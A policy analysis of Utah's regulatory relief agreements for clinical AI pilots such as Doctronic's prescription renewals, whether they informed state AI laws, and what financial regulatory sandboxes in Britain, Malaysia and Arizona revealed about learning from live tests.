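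The pilot could help settle this dispute. A reviewing doctor could first judge a renewal from the information the software had gathered, then judge it again after seeing the patient's full record. If the record rarely changed the decision, the Office's policy would look sensible. If it often did, a stricter rule would be worth the inconvenience. The memorandum does not propose such a test, although phase one would be a good time to run it because a doctor already reads every case.

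### Who prompted the changes

The state has revised the pilot several times, and the Office's documents explain most of the revisions.

| Change | Timing | Apparent cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several risky drugs left off the list | Before launch | Review by doctors and pharmacists whom the state consulted |
| 250 renewals required in each drug group | By late April 2026 | No published reason |
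| Flecainide taken off the list | Proposed in May 2026 | Public comments by members of the medical and pharmacy boards |
| Extra checks for drugs that affect clotting, steroids and a diuretic | Proposed in May 2026 | The same comments |
| Patients encouraged to share health records | Proposed in May 2026 | Critics' objections to the missing records |
| Malpractice disclaimer dropped | Requested in May 2026 | The Office's review of Doctronic's terms |
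| Outside check of Doctronic's data | Under way by mid-2026 | No published reason, but critics had questioned the evidence |
| Butalbital taken off the list | By October 2026 | No published reason |

Flecainide is the easiest case to trace. It treats an irregular heartbeat but can cause dangerous heart rhythms in some patients. The experts the state consulted before launch had left it on the list. Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards then publicly criticised its inclusion, and the Office proposed removing it. The board members could see the problem without any results from the pilot because the state had published the list with the contract.

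The same comments led the Office to propose checks for other drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner such as apixaban, for example, the software should ask about unusual bruising, signs of bleeding in the brain, new painkillers and planned surgery. If the patient answers yes to any of these, it should send the case to a doctor. The first refill should last only 30 days, and the patient should see a doctor after about 90 days. Doctronic should never automatically renew a short course of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone should see a doctor by day 60 and every three months after that.

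These are the most usable safety lessons from the pilot so far. They are public and specific, and another company could copy the questions now. But the lessons came from clinicians' existing knowledge of the drugs, and the Office could have obtained them by publishing the proposal for comment before anyone used the software.

The proposal probably got a somewhat closer reading because the service was live, and a supporter could count that in the pilot's favor. The medical board heard of the proposal through press coverage of the launch. But the state could have asked the board directly, as it now does for new proposals, and that improvement doesn't depend on relaxing any rules.

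Officials may have set the new threshold after noticing in the pilot's early monthly reports that most renewals fell into a few drug groups, but they could equally have realised this from the drug list or heard it from a critic. The reason for butalbital's removal is just as unclear. The list included this habit-forming sedative in a headache medicine, which fitted poorly with Doctronic's promise to focus on drugs with low potential for abuse. No published document connects its removal to a patient.

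The clearest lesson anyone has drawn from the pilot's own results is Oskowitz's idea of making the software less cautious. The idea may be good, but the published data supports it only weakly, because Doctronic's doctors decided which escalations were unnecessary and nobody has reported what happened to those patients afterwards.

It is also uncertain how many of the proposed safeguards are in use. Officials told the medical board that they had improved the requirements on health records and clarified the process for certain drugs, but the Office's public list of contract changes includes only the new threshold and the two removed drugs. Both accounts could be accurate, because the contract lets the Office impose further safeguards without an amendment. But people outside the pilot still can't confirm, for example, that the software now asks patients on apixaban about bruising.

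### The pilot in December 2026

The Office probably formally extended Doctronic's agreement when the first term ended in late October, because Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in mid-November and the company's terms still treated the agreement as current.

There is no public sign that any drug group has entered phase two, which requires the Office's approval. In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, according to ABC News, but that looks optimistic given the October figures. The AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September. If only those count towards the threshold of 250 per group, at most two of the nine groups could have reached it. Under the original rule, the whole pilot would probably have qualified by then. The stricter threshold may therefore have done more than any other amendment to keep doctors checking the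 AI's renewals before they reach patients.

The independent evaluation has no public results yet either. The Office had started it by the time Fierce Healthcare reported on the May data. In November, Nonalgorithmic reported that the state was only then reviewing the company's figures, and that ten volunteer clinicians were doing the work instead of an official auditor. Volunteers with no stake in Doctronic are an improvement on the company's own doctors, but how much their review adds will depend on whether they choose the cases themselves and can see information the software did not collect. Utah announced in October that it would use outside evaluators for its newer health pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*).

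The pilot's slow progress protects patients, but it also limits what Utah has gained from its promise not to enforce the law. Almost everything known about the software's performance comes from cases in which a doctor approved the prescription first. A clinic could collect much of the same evidence without permission for software to prescribe, by letting software propose renewals for its existing patients while its own doctors made every decision. That permission is needed when the software acts before a doctor does, and no results from such cases are public.

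An extension would also delay Doctronic's final report, which should be the fullest account of the pilot. With a full-year extension, the report would be due in November 2027.

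## Whether Utah's agreements have changed its rules

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, officials should learn from a pilot whether a rule needs updating and what the new version should say. Utah has passed several AI laws since the first agreement, and the Office lists some of them as laws it has supported. But legislators might have passed the same laws without the agreements, because of a news story, a lobbyist or a survey.

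Three questions help to tell these cases apart:

1. Did the agreement produce data before anyone drafted the bill?
2. Did officials or legislators cite that data when they argued for the bill?
3. Would the law probably have passed without the agreement?

If drafting started before any data existed, the pilot's results can't have shaped the original bill, although they might have led to amendments. A unanimous vote or similar laws in other states would suggest that a law would have passed without the pilot, but judging this is partly guesswork.

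### The mental-health chatbot law

The subject and timing of H.B. 452, which regulates mental-health chatbots, suggest at first that the law came from an agreement. ElizaChat, the programme's first applicant, makes an app that offers teenagers emotional support through their schools. It signed its agreement on 2 December 2024. Governor Cox signed H.B. 452 less than four months later, in late March 2025 (Gluck, 2025, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*).

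The relief Utah gave ElizaChat was modest. The company's app isn't meant to provide therapy, but a conversation with an unhappy teenager could turn into something only a licensed therapist may do. If that happens, the company has 30 days to correct it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Mitigation Agreement with ElizaChat*. In return, ElizaChat promised to meet data-privacy standards and refer severe cases to trusted adults.

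The bill was too far along for the pilot's results to have shaped it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy announced the ElizaChat agreement in its *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), a set of slides for legislators, and said in the same slides that it was already drafting legislation. It also listed the main proposals: consumer protections, guidance for licensed professionals and a safe harbour for developers.

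It is also unclear whether any students were using the app before the law passed. The agreement allows a phased rollout in school districts, but the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page about the pilot, *ElizaChat*, gives no launch date, number of users or results.

The Office had other evidence from a survey of licensed professionals across Utah, a listening tour, panels and focus groups. About 5% of the state's therapists reported that AI had harmed a client. The slides also mentioned a suicide linked to Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. The survey figure doesn't show how many clients were harmed or how badly, but it was evidence of harm from products already in use, and officials obtained it without relaxing any rule.

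The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* credits the Office's "research and stakeholder engagement" with helping to inform H.B. 452 and doesn't mention ElizaChat. Utah Policy's news release *Utah paves the way in AI governance* makes a stronger claim, that the Office's recommendations "directly informed and became" the law after the Office consulted hundreds of experts. The release also treats ElizaChat's success as evidence that the programme works, but the Office has published nothing that would show whether the pilot succeeded.

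ElizaChat may still have influenced the safe harbour. The Office proposed to protect developers from unlicensed-practice laws and certain negligence claims if they followed clinical best practice, kept humans overseeing the system until they had shown it was safe, monitored bad outcomes and paid for an outside safety audit. Under the final law, a company accused of unlicensed practice can defend itself by showing that it wrote a safety policy, filed it with the state and followed it. Any chatbot company can therefore seek protection from unlicensed-practice claims, as ElizaChat had done in its own negotiations.

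Officials were discussing that problem with ElizaChat in the same months they were preparing the bill. Working through it with a real company probably gave them a better idea of where emotional support ends and therapy begins. That would be a useful lesson, but it would have come from the negotiation, and the Office could have had the same conversation without granting relief.

H.B. 452 would probably have passed without the agreement. Legislators supported it unanimously, and its limits on selling users' data and targeting them with advertising address concerns that have little to do with licensing. Without the agreement, though, the bill's safe harbour might have been different or absent.

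The Office has learned something from ElizaChat since then. The Office's director, Zach Boyd, found the company's data sharing educational, according to Government Technology's *Utah AI Policy Office Director*. *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026), from the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform, record that his staff told the committee in January 2026 that the reports had focused on how well the app's guardrails worked and where they might need adjusting. A school district in another state would want to know which guardrails failed, and the Office hasn't published that.

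### The other laws on the Office's list

The Office lists four other laws it supported, and all four fail on the first question. S.B. 149 created the Office, so it came before every agreement. S.B. 226 (2025) covers disclosure when a business uses generative AI in a consumer transaction. The Office says it extends the 2024 disclosure rules, while Gluck says it narrows them. On either reading, it concerns ordinary consumer dealings and not the licensing problem in ElizaChat's agreement.

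H.B. 276 (2026) lets people act against intimate deepfakes of themselves and requires a kind of digital fingerprint that helps viewers tell whether a photo or video is authentic. The law came partly from the learning agenda of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, a short list of topics the Office chooses to study. The 2025 topic was data provenance, or how to establish where an image or document came from. The Office studied which methods hold up in normal use and noted that some fail when someone takes an ordinary screenshot. This technical research informed the law, but none of the agreements concerned deepfakes.

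H.B. 408 (2026), which lets people move their data from one social media platform to another, has just as little to do with the pilots. Experience with the agreements probably contributed to H.B. 320, but that law mostly rewrote the programme's own terms.

### What the Office told legislators

The annual reports to the Business and Labor Interim Committee should be the best place to find lessons from the pilots. The 2024 report covered harm from mental-health chatbots at length, but its evidence came from surveys and news. Its notes on regulatory mitigation describe the benefit as "a sense of safety for school districts to move forward", which is a reason for schools to adopt the app but doesn't show whether the app is safe.

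Boyd presented the 2025 report on 16 September, according to the *Minutes* (2025) of the Utah Legislature's Business and Labor Interim Committee. Doctronic had not yet signed, so any results from pilots must have come from ElizaChat or from Dentacor, a dental company. The minutes record that Boyd covered "research, findings, and outcomes" and that members asked questions, but they don't include any of the findings.

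The Utah Office of Legislative Research and General Counsel's *2025 Interim Report* (2025) lists the AI policy report among the items that led to no committee legislation. A separate committee bill made generative AI part of the consumer-protection division's work, mostly as part of a reorganisation of existing law. Individual legislators can also sponsor bills, as they did with H.B. 276, so the committee's inaction doesn't prove the report had no influence.

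The 2026 report was due before 30 November and was supposed to include findings on healthcare AI, but it has apparently not become public. The Office's other topics for the year are liability and agentic AI, meaning systems that book, buy or file things on someone's behalf.

### Six agreements besides Doctronic's

| Company | What the agreement covers | Start | Latest public status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
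| ElizaChat | Emotional support for school students | Signed December 2024 | Unclear whether the term has ended |
| Dentacor | Dental diagnosis from X-rays | May 2025 | Unclear whether the term has ended |
| Legion Health | Renewals of psychiatric drugs | 2026 | Among the current pilots in October 2026 |
| Nolla Health | Diagnosis and treatment of mild acne | Autumn 2026 | Launched |
| August AI | Routine prescription renewals | Approved by October 2026 | Not begun on 8 October |
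| Expect Fitness | Pelvic floor physical therapy plans | Approved by October 2026 | Not begun on 8 October |

None of these pilots appears to have produced a public report of its results. That is unsurprising for the newest ones, but ElizaChat and Dentacor have had more than a year.

Dentacor's agreement is the least documented. Government Technology dates Dentacor's partnership with the Office to May 2025, and Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reported in March 2026 that the Office had approved the company's tool. The relief presumably concerns the rules on who may diagnose dental disease. If the agreement ran for the usual twelve months without an extension, it ended in spring 2026 and no final report has followed. In its answers to common questions, the Office calls prescription refills the first clinical use it authorised, overlooking Dentacor.

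Legion Health's agreement is more informative because it sets a minimum rate at which doctors must find the software's decisions correct. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the licensing division will not enforce certain rules for twelve months while Legion's software renews prescriptions for maintenance drugs that treat conditions such as depression and anxiety. The software can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines, and it must refer the patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or a pregnancy. A doctor reviews each of the first 250 requests before it goes to the pharmacy, and the software's decisions must match the doctor's more than 98% of the time. Doctors review the next 1,000 afterwards, and the rate must exceed 99%.

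To pass, Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 cases and nine in the next 1,000. Software with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a one-in-eight chance of passing the first stage. Doctronic's software, whose first reviewers endorsed 91% of its recommended renewals, would almost certainly fail. The pass mark lets outsiders judge whether Legion has earned lighter review, although it measures agreement, not harm.

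Nolla Health's agreement lets software start a treatment, not just continue one. Adults in Utah send facial images and answer questions, and the system chooses from preapproved topical treatments. The agreement doesn't cover severe acne. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, as ASCO AI in Oncology reported. For the next 500, the system prescribes on its own and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

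A hundred patients are too few to rule out a harm rate of 3%, even if all of them do well. That may be tolerable for acne creams, since the most likely injury is irritated skin. Because the threshold is low, Nolla could also reach unsupervised prescribing before Doctronic does, which would give Utah its first results from prescriptions that no doctor approved in advance. Nolla says clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases. The pilot will show whether that rate holds under the state's reporting, as with Doctronic's figure at launch.

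August AI, a health companion app, will renew existing prescriptions. Expect Fitness will screen adult women for symptoms and design exercise plans for them, work that physical therapists ordinarily do.

The Office has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health to test tools and report back, according to Utah News Dispatch's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). These may be more useful for learning about harm than the start-ups' pilots, because a hospital system can often see what happened to a patient after the software made its recommendation, while Doctronic depends on the patient getting in touch.

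### What later agreements took from earlier ones

The clearest lesson carried from one agreement to another came from the dispute over Doctronic's malpractice disclaimer. Nolla's contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids any user terms that limit the company's liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. Nolla also had to submit its terms to the Office before launch. Patients are therefore better protected from the start, although the lesson came from reading a website rather than from observing the software in use.

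Outside review has also become more formal since the medical board objected that the state had not consulted it about Doctronic. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy now sends clinical proposals to practising clinicians, an advisory network and a working group of board members, and most applicants go through several rounds of revision. In 2026 it issued a public notice, *Call for Reviewers*, to recruit more healthcare professionals. The board's objection probably prompted at least the working group.

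The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* also requires applicants to provide their insurance or liability policy before signing an agreement, along with a working version of the product that officials can try to break. It is unclear whether the insurance requirement is a lesson from Doctronic's pilot, because the office says its agreements with all three refill companies, including Doctronic, require malpractice insurance or self-insurance.

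Reporting may be the most important improvement, if companies comply. The Office now expects each company to issue a quarterly public report with its current phase, the results that allowed it to advance, and a general description of the cases in which reviewers disagreed with the AI. The report should also compare how often reviewers disagree with the AI with how often they disagree with each other, a comparison missing from Doctronic's published figures.

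The Office writes only that it "expects" these public reports, which is weaker than a contractual duty. The company's annual report to the Office must also combine its lessons learned with any request for an extension or a change in the law, and a company arguing for more time is unlikely to dwell on its failures in the same document.

Nolla's contract provides for outside auditors whom the Office has vetted, which should help. But any data on individual patients that they receive for external validation must have identifying details removed. This protects privacy but would make it hard for an auditor to find out whether a patient later went to hospital.

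The Office may not have enough staff to use all this information. In January 2026 it had five full-time employees and charged companies no fees. If all seven agreements ran at once, those five would receive 84 monthly reports a year while also meeting monthly with each company, vetting new applicants and drafting legislation.

### How research and agreements could work together

The Office describes its research and its agreements as parts of one process, in which findings feed into published guidance, the terms of new agreements and advice to the Legislature. It doesn't claim that each pilot leads to its own law. By its account, officials learned from the survey of therapists what to worry about, and the ElizaChat agreement let them write safeguards for one company before legislators wrote them for everyone. The Office also turned its research into a 54-page guide to using AI in mental health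 care, which any therapist can follow.

This is a sensible way to make policy, and working on a real case probably improves the drafting. But it justifies granting relief only if the trial teaches officials something before they write the general rule. With ElizaChat, the general rule came too soon for that. Boyd also told Government Technology that it had been "shockingly easy" to get advice on AI regulation, which saved the state the cost of hiring outside experts. If experts are that willing to help, the state needs relief only to learn what they can't tell it, such as how the software performs when no human checks it first.

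A draft law on clinical AI is a better test of the Office's argument, because this time a pilot came first. The Office posted it on 24 November 2026 with Representative Dave Shallenberger, for the 2027 session. According to Nonalgorithmic, it would divide clinical AI into three classes:

- Assistive systems draft notes or suggest a diagnosis, and a licensed provider decides what to do.
- Directive systems act before a provider reviews the decision, under an approved written protocol.
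- Integrated autonomous systems diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review".

A review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider assessed the specific output for the specific patient before the patient received it. Checking only a sample of outputs or checking them afterwards would not count. The later stages of the Doctronic, Legion and Nolla pilots rely on those kinds of review. A review by a clinician with too many cases or too little information would not count either, which addresses a concern that Public Citizen and several doctors raised about Doctronic.

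By November the Office had several months of data from Doctronic, so the draft passes the first test. But the provisions that look most like lessons from the pilot follow the arguments about it more closely than its results. Nobody needed data on agreement rates or patient outcomes to see that a late check can't stop a bad prescription, or that an agreement shouldn't waive malpractice liability, which the draft would also forbid.

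Utah might well have written a clinical AI law without any pilots. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reported that 22 states enacted 33 laws on AI in health care between January and the end of July 2026. Most of those states had no programme like Utah's. But the detailed definition of meaningful review seems less likely without the Doctronic pilot, because the pilot gave officials and their critics a specific arrangement to argue about.

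The draft would apply to organisations that never signed an agreement, if it passes. Hospitals would have to record the version of every AI tool they run, which patients they use it on and whom they notify when it fails. These records could make later incidents much easier to trace.

It would let directive and autonomous systems, such as Doctronic's, operate only under a regulatory mitigation agreement, making the sandbox their permanent route to the market. This is probably right on the present evidence, because fewer than 600 renewals under a doctor's supervision can't justify letting every company prescribe without one. But current law limits each agreement to three years. Unless legislators change that limit or write a general rule for autonomous systems, even a company with an excellent record would eventually have to stop or put its doctors back in charge.

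## What financial sandboxes taught regulators, and what they did for firms

Financial regulators began running sandboxes in 2016, about eight years before Utah's first AI agreement. A sandbox can help the firms that enter it, for example by making it easier for them to raise money, and it can teach the regulator something. Accounts of how the financial sandboxes performed often treat these two outcomes as one. Economists have measured the help to firms fairly carefully, but the evidence that regulators learned comes mostly from regulators describing their own programmes.

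### Raising money after entry

The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, accepted 118 firms into its sandbox in five cohorts between November 2016 and April 2019. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, looked these firms up in PitchBook, a commercial database of investment deals. They excluded firms with incomplete records and large companies such as HSBC, which left 56 start-ups. They recorded how much capital each one raised in every quarter from early 2014 to mid-2019.

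The researchers compared firms that had just entered the sandbox with firms that would enter in a later cohort. The FCA eventually accepted all of them, so the comparison isn't between strong applicants and weak ones. Comparing the same firm before and after entry would be misleading, because start-ups often raise more money as they grow and investors' enthusiasm for financial technology rose and fell during those years.

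Firms that had entered a sandbox raised about 15% more capital than firms still waiting to enter. Their chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by about 3 percentage points, from an average of about 6%. The effect was strongest in the third quarter after entry and disappeared after about two years.

The researchers then compared 54 of the firms with 158 that never entered the sandbox but were similar in traits such as age, industry and location. The results were almost identical to those of the earlier analysis. The published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), keeps both headline figures and also reports that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and to patent inventions.

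The first version also converts the 15% into about $700,000 per firm, which is 15% of an average deal of $4.7 million. Most firms raised nothing in most quarters, so few would have gained close to that amount in a typical quarter.

### A stamp of approval or a better firm

Investors may treat acceptance into the FCA's sandbox as a sign that a firm is good. They may also worry less about legal trouble, because an FCA case officer helps each firm understand the rules. Or the firm may have been about to raise money anyway.

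Cornelli and colleagues found some evidence for the first two explanations. Funding rose soon after entry, as one would expect if investors were reacting to the acceptance itself rather than gradually discovering that the firm was good. The effect was larger for small, young firms, which investors know least about. It was smaller for firms whose chief executive had a background in law, which suggests that other firms valued the legal help.

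The study can't separate how much of the 15% came from reputation and how much from legal help, because each firm received both at about the same time. It also can't fully rule out timing, since a firm may apply when its product is nearly ready, which is also a natural time to look for investors. Funding did not rise unusually before entry, but a firm could still have planned its application and fundraising together. The comparison with matched firms doesn't solve this problem, because those firms were not rejected applicants and may never have wanted a place in the sandbox.

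Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five cohorts and found no clear benefit from taking part. They compared 38 sandbox firms with 38 fast-growing companies from the same industries and founding years. The sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters, against 12.8% for the comparison firms. But the sandbox firms' rate fell from 19.6% before entry to 16.2% afterwards, and their assets and staff numbers didn't grow significantly after entry. They conclude that the sandbox was better at selecting promising firms than at improving them.

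The two studies disagree less than they seem to. After adjusting for industry and period, Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entering the sandbox reduced the chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of nearly 6. That range includes the 3-point rise in the other study, although it excludes a 50% increase from this sample's higher starting level. Hellmann and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how each study handles firms' characteristics. The sandbox probably helped some firms raise money, but the 15% figure is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

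Neither study measured harm to customers, and Cornelli and colleagues wrote that it was too early to assess effects on consumers or financial stability. A dangerous product can attract investors too, and the sandbox's reputation may even make customers less careful. Firms told the consultancy Deloitte, in interviews quoted by Hellmann and colleagues, that acceptance into the sandbox gave them more credibility with customers and investors, even though the FCA had stressed that it doesn't "pick winners".

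### What the FCA reported from its first tests

The FCA's 2017 report on lessons learned covers the first two cohorts. The FCA accepted 50 of 146 applicants, and 41 of the 50 had tested a product or were still testing one. The other nine never started, in some cases because they couldn't find the business partner they needed.

The FCA most often gave firms a restricted authorisation, a licence limited to the size of the test. This is a smaller concession than Utah's, because the British start-up had to qualify for a licence, while Doctronic's software operates without one.

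Every firm needed a plan for ending its test without hurting customers, and the FCA added safeguards to suit the product. One firm promised customers that it would sell their house within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value without interest. The FCA made the firm hold extra capital in case the houses didn't sell. Many firms that sent money abroad through digital currencies had to guarantee refunds if the money went missing. Qualified advisers usually checked financial advice given by software.

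Most of the reported findings concern whether the products worked and whether people wanted them. One firm sent money from Britain to South Africa in under an hour, at rates 5–50% cheaper than the best alternative. The tests also showed the risks of such transfers, including sudden changes in a digital currency's value and a shortage of exchanges willing to convert it. In another test, customers who used a savings product saved significantly more than a control group. That comparison is better than anything Utah has published about Doctronic, but the report doesn't name the product or say how much more its users saved.

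The report contains much less information about harm. It states that every test followed the standard safeguards, but it doesn't count complaints, losses or errors that the safeguards caught. Only one firm had to use its exit plan, for a product with too few customers.

The advice tests were a missed opportunity. In one of them, an experienced adviser sat with the customer and corrected the software's recommendations where necessary, so the firm could use the corrections to improve its algorithm. Other firms building similar software could have learned a lot from a list of those corrections, but the report doesn't say how many there were or what the software got wrong.

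The FCA wrote that it would use the insights in its policymaking and supervision, but it named no rule or guidance that had changed as a result. The clearest lesson for regulators was that some banks appeared to refuse accounts to whole categories of sandbox firms, particularly those using digital currencies or shared ledgers, and a few firms couldn't run their tests as planned. The firms might have told the FCA about this without a sandbox, but seeing it happen repeatedly probably made the problem harder to dismiss.

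Later assessments also focused on the firms. Deloitte's *FCA's regulatory sandbox process brings benefits and challenges to participating firms* (2018) reported that firms broadly supported the scheme but wanted more clarity about what happened when they left. ScaleUp Institute's *FCA Regulatory Sandbox* (2020) reported that firms in the first cohort had raised £135 million and that 80% of successful applicants were still operating. Neither figure has a comparison group, so they add little to the fundraising studies.

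### Tracing a new rule to a test

The World Bank's finding that live testing changed the rules for about half of regulators comes from an early 2019 survey it ran with CGAP, a group that works on financial services for poor people. CGAP's *Regulatory Sandbox Global Survey* (2019) reports 31 responses from the 62 regulators approached.

CGAP's *Do Regulatory Sandboxes Impact Financial Inclusion?* describes the answers more loosely. Half of the respondents had changed rules "in relation to sandbox testing and similar initiatives", which could include changes prompted by meetings or an advice service. CGAP also examined public information on nearly 100 firms in 12 sandboxes and found "little evidence" that the programmes had led to formal changes in regulation. It acknowledged that the effects might be informal or slow to appear.

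Regulators can see internal discussions that CGAP couldn't. An outsider who wants to know whether a sandbox test changed a rule has to look at individual cases.

Malaysia's sandbox is one of the better examples. The central bank set up a special track to test whether banks could check new customers' identities online instead of in person. Two financial technology firms and seven banks took part, according to the World Bank. MoneyMatch, a money-transfer company and one of the sandbox's first participants, tested video calls and facial recognition. In June 2019, it received approval to use these checks. That December, the central bank published draft requirements for online identity checks that would apply to other firms too.

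The order of events fits the claim that the tests informed the rule. But the central bank designed the track to modernise the rule, so it had probably already decided to change it, and the tests more likely affected the details than the decision itself. The World Bank doesn't report how often the new checks accepted an impostor, which is what a bank in another country would most want to know.

Thailand's central bank took a similar approach to payments by QR code. It admitted eight financial institutions and approved five of them to offer the service to the public, and the tests helped it develop common standards with the industry. In Kenya, the capital markets regulator used a trial by Pezesha, a platform that lets investors lend to small businesses, to prepare guidelines on that kind of crowdfunding. In these cases, a test contributed to rules that cover other firms. They show that regulators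 found workable ways to permit a product, but they don't show how much harm the product caused.

The World Bank also reported that no jurisdiction had recorded a consumer complaint against a sandbox firm, but this is weak evidence that consumers were not harmed. Only about 70% of the 23 surveyed regulators with sandboxes had put consumer safeguards in place, so customers in some countries may have had no obvious way to complain to the regulator. Someone who receives bad pension advice may also not realise it for years. The World Bank suggested surveying customers after a test, which would be a much better way to find out whether they had been harmed.

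### Fourteen firms in Arizona

Arizona's 2018 sandbox offered firms an exchange much like Utah's. Evan Daniels, the sandbox's lawyer at the attorney general's office, described it as relief from "one-size-fits-all" requirements in return for closer involvement by the office (quoted in LexBlog). The regulator and the firm could watch the market together and adjust the terms as needed.

The law gave the state ways to learn from the tests. The attorney general can require regular reports and ask for a participant's records, according to a summary by the Arizona House of Representatives. If a product fails during its test, the firm must also report what it did to protect customers, under a provision reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Arizona Statutes*.

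Few firms joined Arizona's sandbox. *Sandbox Alumni*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, lists 13 former participants, the last of which left in October 2023. In March 2026, the office's *Sandbox Participants* listed one current firm, a payments company that had joined three years earlier.

The alumni list describes each firm's product and gives its entry and exit dates. It contains no results, and it omits how many customers each firm had, whether any lost money, and why the firm left. The public can't easily obtain the missing information, because the office's *Sandbox Application* form states that information submitted with an application is not a public record. The office did publish a press release about one graduate's success.

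Arizona Legislature's *41-1491.10. Reports; studies* requires the attorney general to describe the sandbox's results in the same public annual report that counts housing-discrimination complaints. Arizona Attorney General's Office's *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has no heading for the sandbox in its table of contents, but the results could appear under another heading or in a separate document.

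The attorney general's office was still accepting applications to the programme in May 2026. According to West Virginia University's *What Are Regulatory Sandboxes?*, legislators have extended the programme beyond finance. They also passed bills in 2024 and 2025 to bring blockchain products and digital assets more clearly within its scope, but both were vetoed. The programme will expire on 1 July 2028 unless legislators renew it.

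Arizona did well by American standards. The Pelican Institute (2022), which supports sandboxes, counted 18 in the United States and found that only five had ever had a participant. RealClearPolicy's *State Lawmakers Need to Make Regulatory Sandboxes a Success* (2022) reported that Wyoming's two had attracted no participants almost two years after opening, and that financial and insurance sandboxes in Kentucky, Nevada and Utah were also empty.

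Supporters of state sandboxes mostly blame the terms for the lack of participants. Nashua Telegraph's *How sandbox programs can help promote innovation and consumer welfare* (2022) points out that the most burdensome financial rules are federal, so a state can't waive them or stop a federal agency from enforcing them. Wyoming also required firms to have a physical presence in the state, and the Mercatus Center thinks this discouraged companies that only wanted a temporary test. Consumer advocates who criticized sandboxes feared that looser licensing would expose people to abusive products such as high-interest loans, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Relaxed Rules Attract Entrepreneurs to State Sandboxes* (2021).

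### Why a nearly empty sandbox teaches little

Suppose that one in 50 new financial firms has a business model that would seriously harm its customers. If firms entered at random, a sandbox with 14 participants would have about a 25% chance of including at least one such firm. With 118 participants, as in the UK's first five cohorts, the chance would be about 91%. These figures are probably optimistic, because firms don't enter at random and a regulator could still overlook a harmful firm in the sandbox.

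Arizona's small numbers were a bigger problem because its firms had little in common. They included a home-repair lender, a cash-management club for medical marijuana providers, a service for comparing solar and wind investments, and a company selling physical coins loaded with bitcoin. If the lender's customers had fallen behind on their payments, officials would have had no similar lender in the sandbox to compare it with.

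Malaysia's identity-check track had only nine participants, but they all worked on the same question. A regulator with few applicants can therefore still learn something if it chooses a narrow subject, as CGAP recommends. Utah's three agreements on prescription renewals are closer to Malaysia's model than to Arizona's, and they would be even more useful if the companies reported their errors in the same way.

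Low uptake probably means that a state's rules are not what is holding firms back, or that the relief is too limited to be worth the trouble. Legislators should want to know this, but they could find out more cheaply by asking firms before setting up a programme.

Regulators have tended to respond to low uptake by making the offer more generous. Australia's first sandbox, which opened in December 2016, attracted one start-up in seven months. The government then doubled the maximum test from 12 months to 24 and allowed more kinds of product, according to the World Bank. It also added some safeguards, including a duty to tell customers about the exemption. The change may well have been sensible, but the government made it because too few firms had applied, not because evidence showed that the original limits were stricter than safety required.

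### Experience that never reaches a report

Defenders of financial sandboxes can fairly object that published reports miss what officials learn informally. The FCA wrote that it could share what it learned from its tests with the staff who supervise other firms. CGAP looked for formal rule changes, so it would have missed any benefit to those firms' customers from this sharing.

Other regulators chose to work with new firms without a sandbox. Germany's regulators decided against one partly because they worried that admitting firms would create conflicts of interest. They relied instead on an advice service for innovative firms. Morocco's central bank considered a sandbox but dropped the idea, in part because new legislation takes so long that a firm might pass its test and still be unable to operate.

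Some knowledge may also spread through the market. Hellmann and colleagues found that when a firm entered the UK sandbox, more start-ups appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more companies in that industry raised money after a year. They suggest that competitors can copy a solution the regulator has accepted. For example, one British crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves by completing short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same method.

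If that explanation is right, firms that never entered the sandbox learned something useful from it. The pattern is not conclusive, because a fashionable industry might also attract sandbox applicants and new start-ups at around the same time. The competitors would have learned how to satisfy the regulator, which protects customers only if the regulator accepted a good method. The study does not show whether investors who passed the quizzes understood the risks.

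Another reply is that regulators never promised that sandboxes would produce safety research. The FCA set up its sandbox to promote competition in consumers' interests, and cheaper money transfers benefit the people who use them. On that view, the fundraising results count as a success. This is a good defence of the British scheme, but it offers little support for liability relief that is justified mainly by the evidence it will produce.

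### The UK's live tests of AI

The FCA now runs a separate scheme, AI Live Testing, for financial firms that are ready to use AI with real customers. It planned two cohorts of about five to ten firms each and began working with the first in October 2025 (FCA, 2025). The second started testing in April 2026 and was due to finish by the end of the year (FCA, 2026).

The scheme appears to offer firms more help with testing than relief from rules. The FCA has chosen to rely on its existing rules rather than add new ones for AI, so participants have no AI-specific rules to be exempted from. Advai, a British company that tests AI systems, provides technical support. It could also give the FCA better evidence than the firms' own reports if it examines the systems directly and the FCA publishes the findings.

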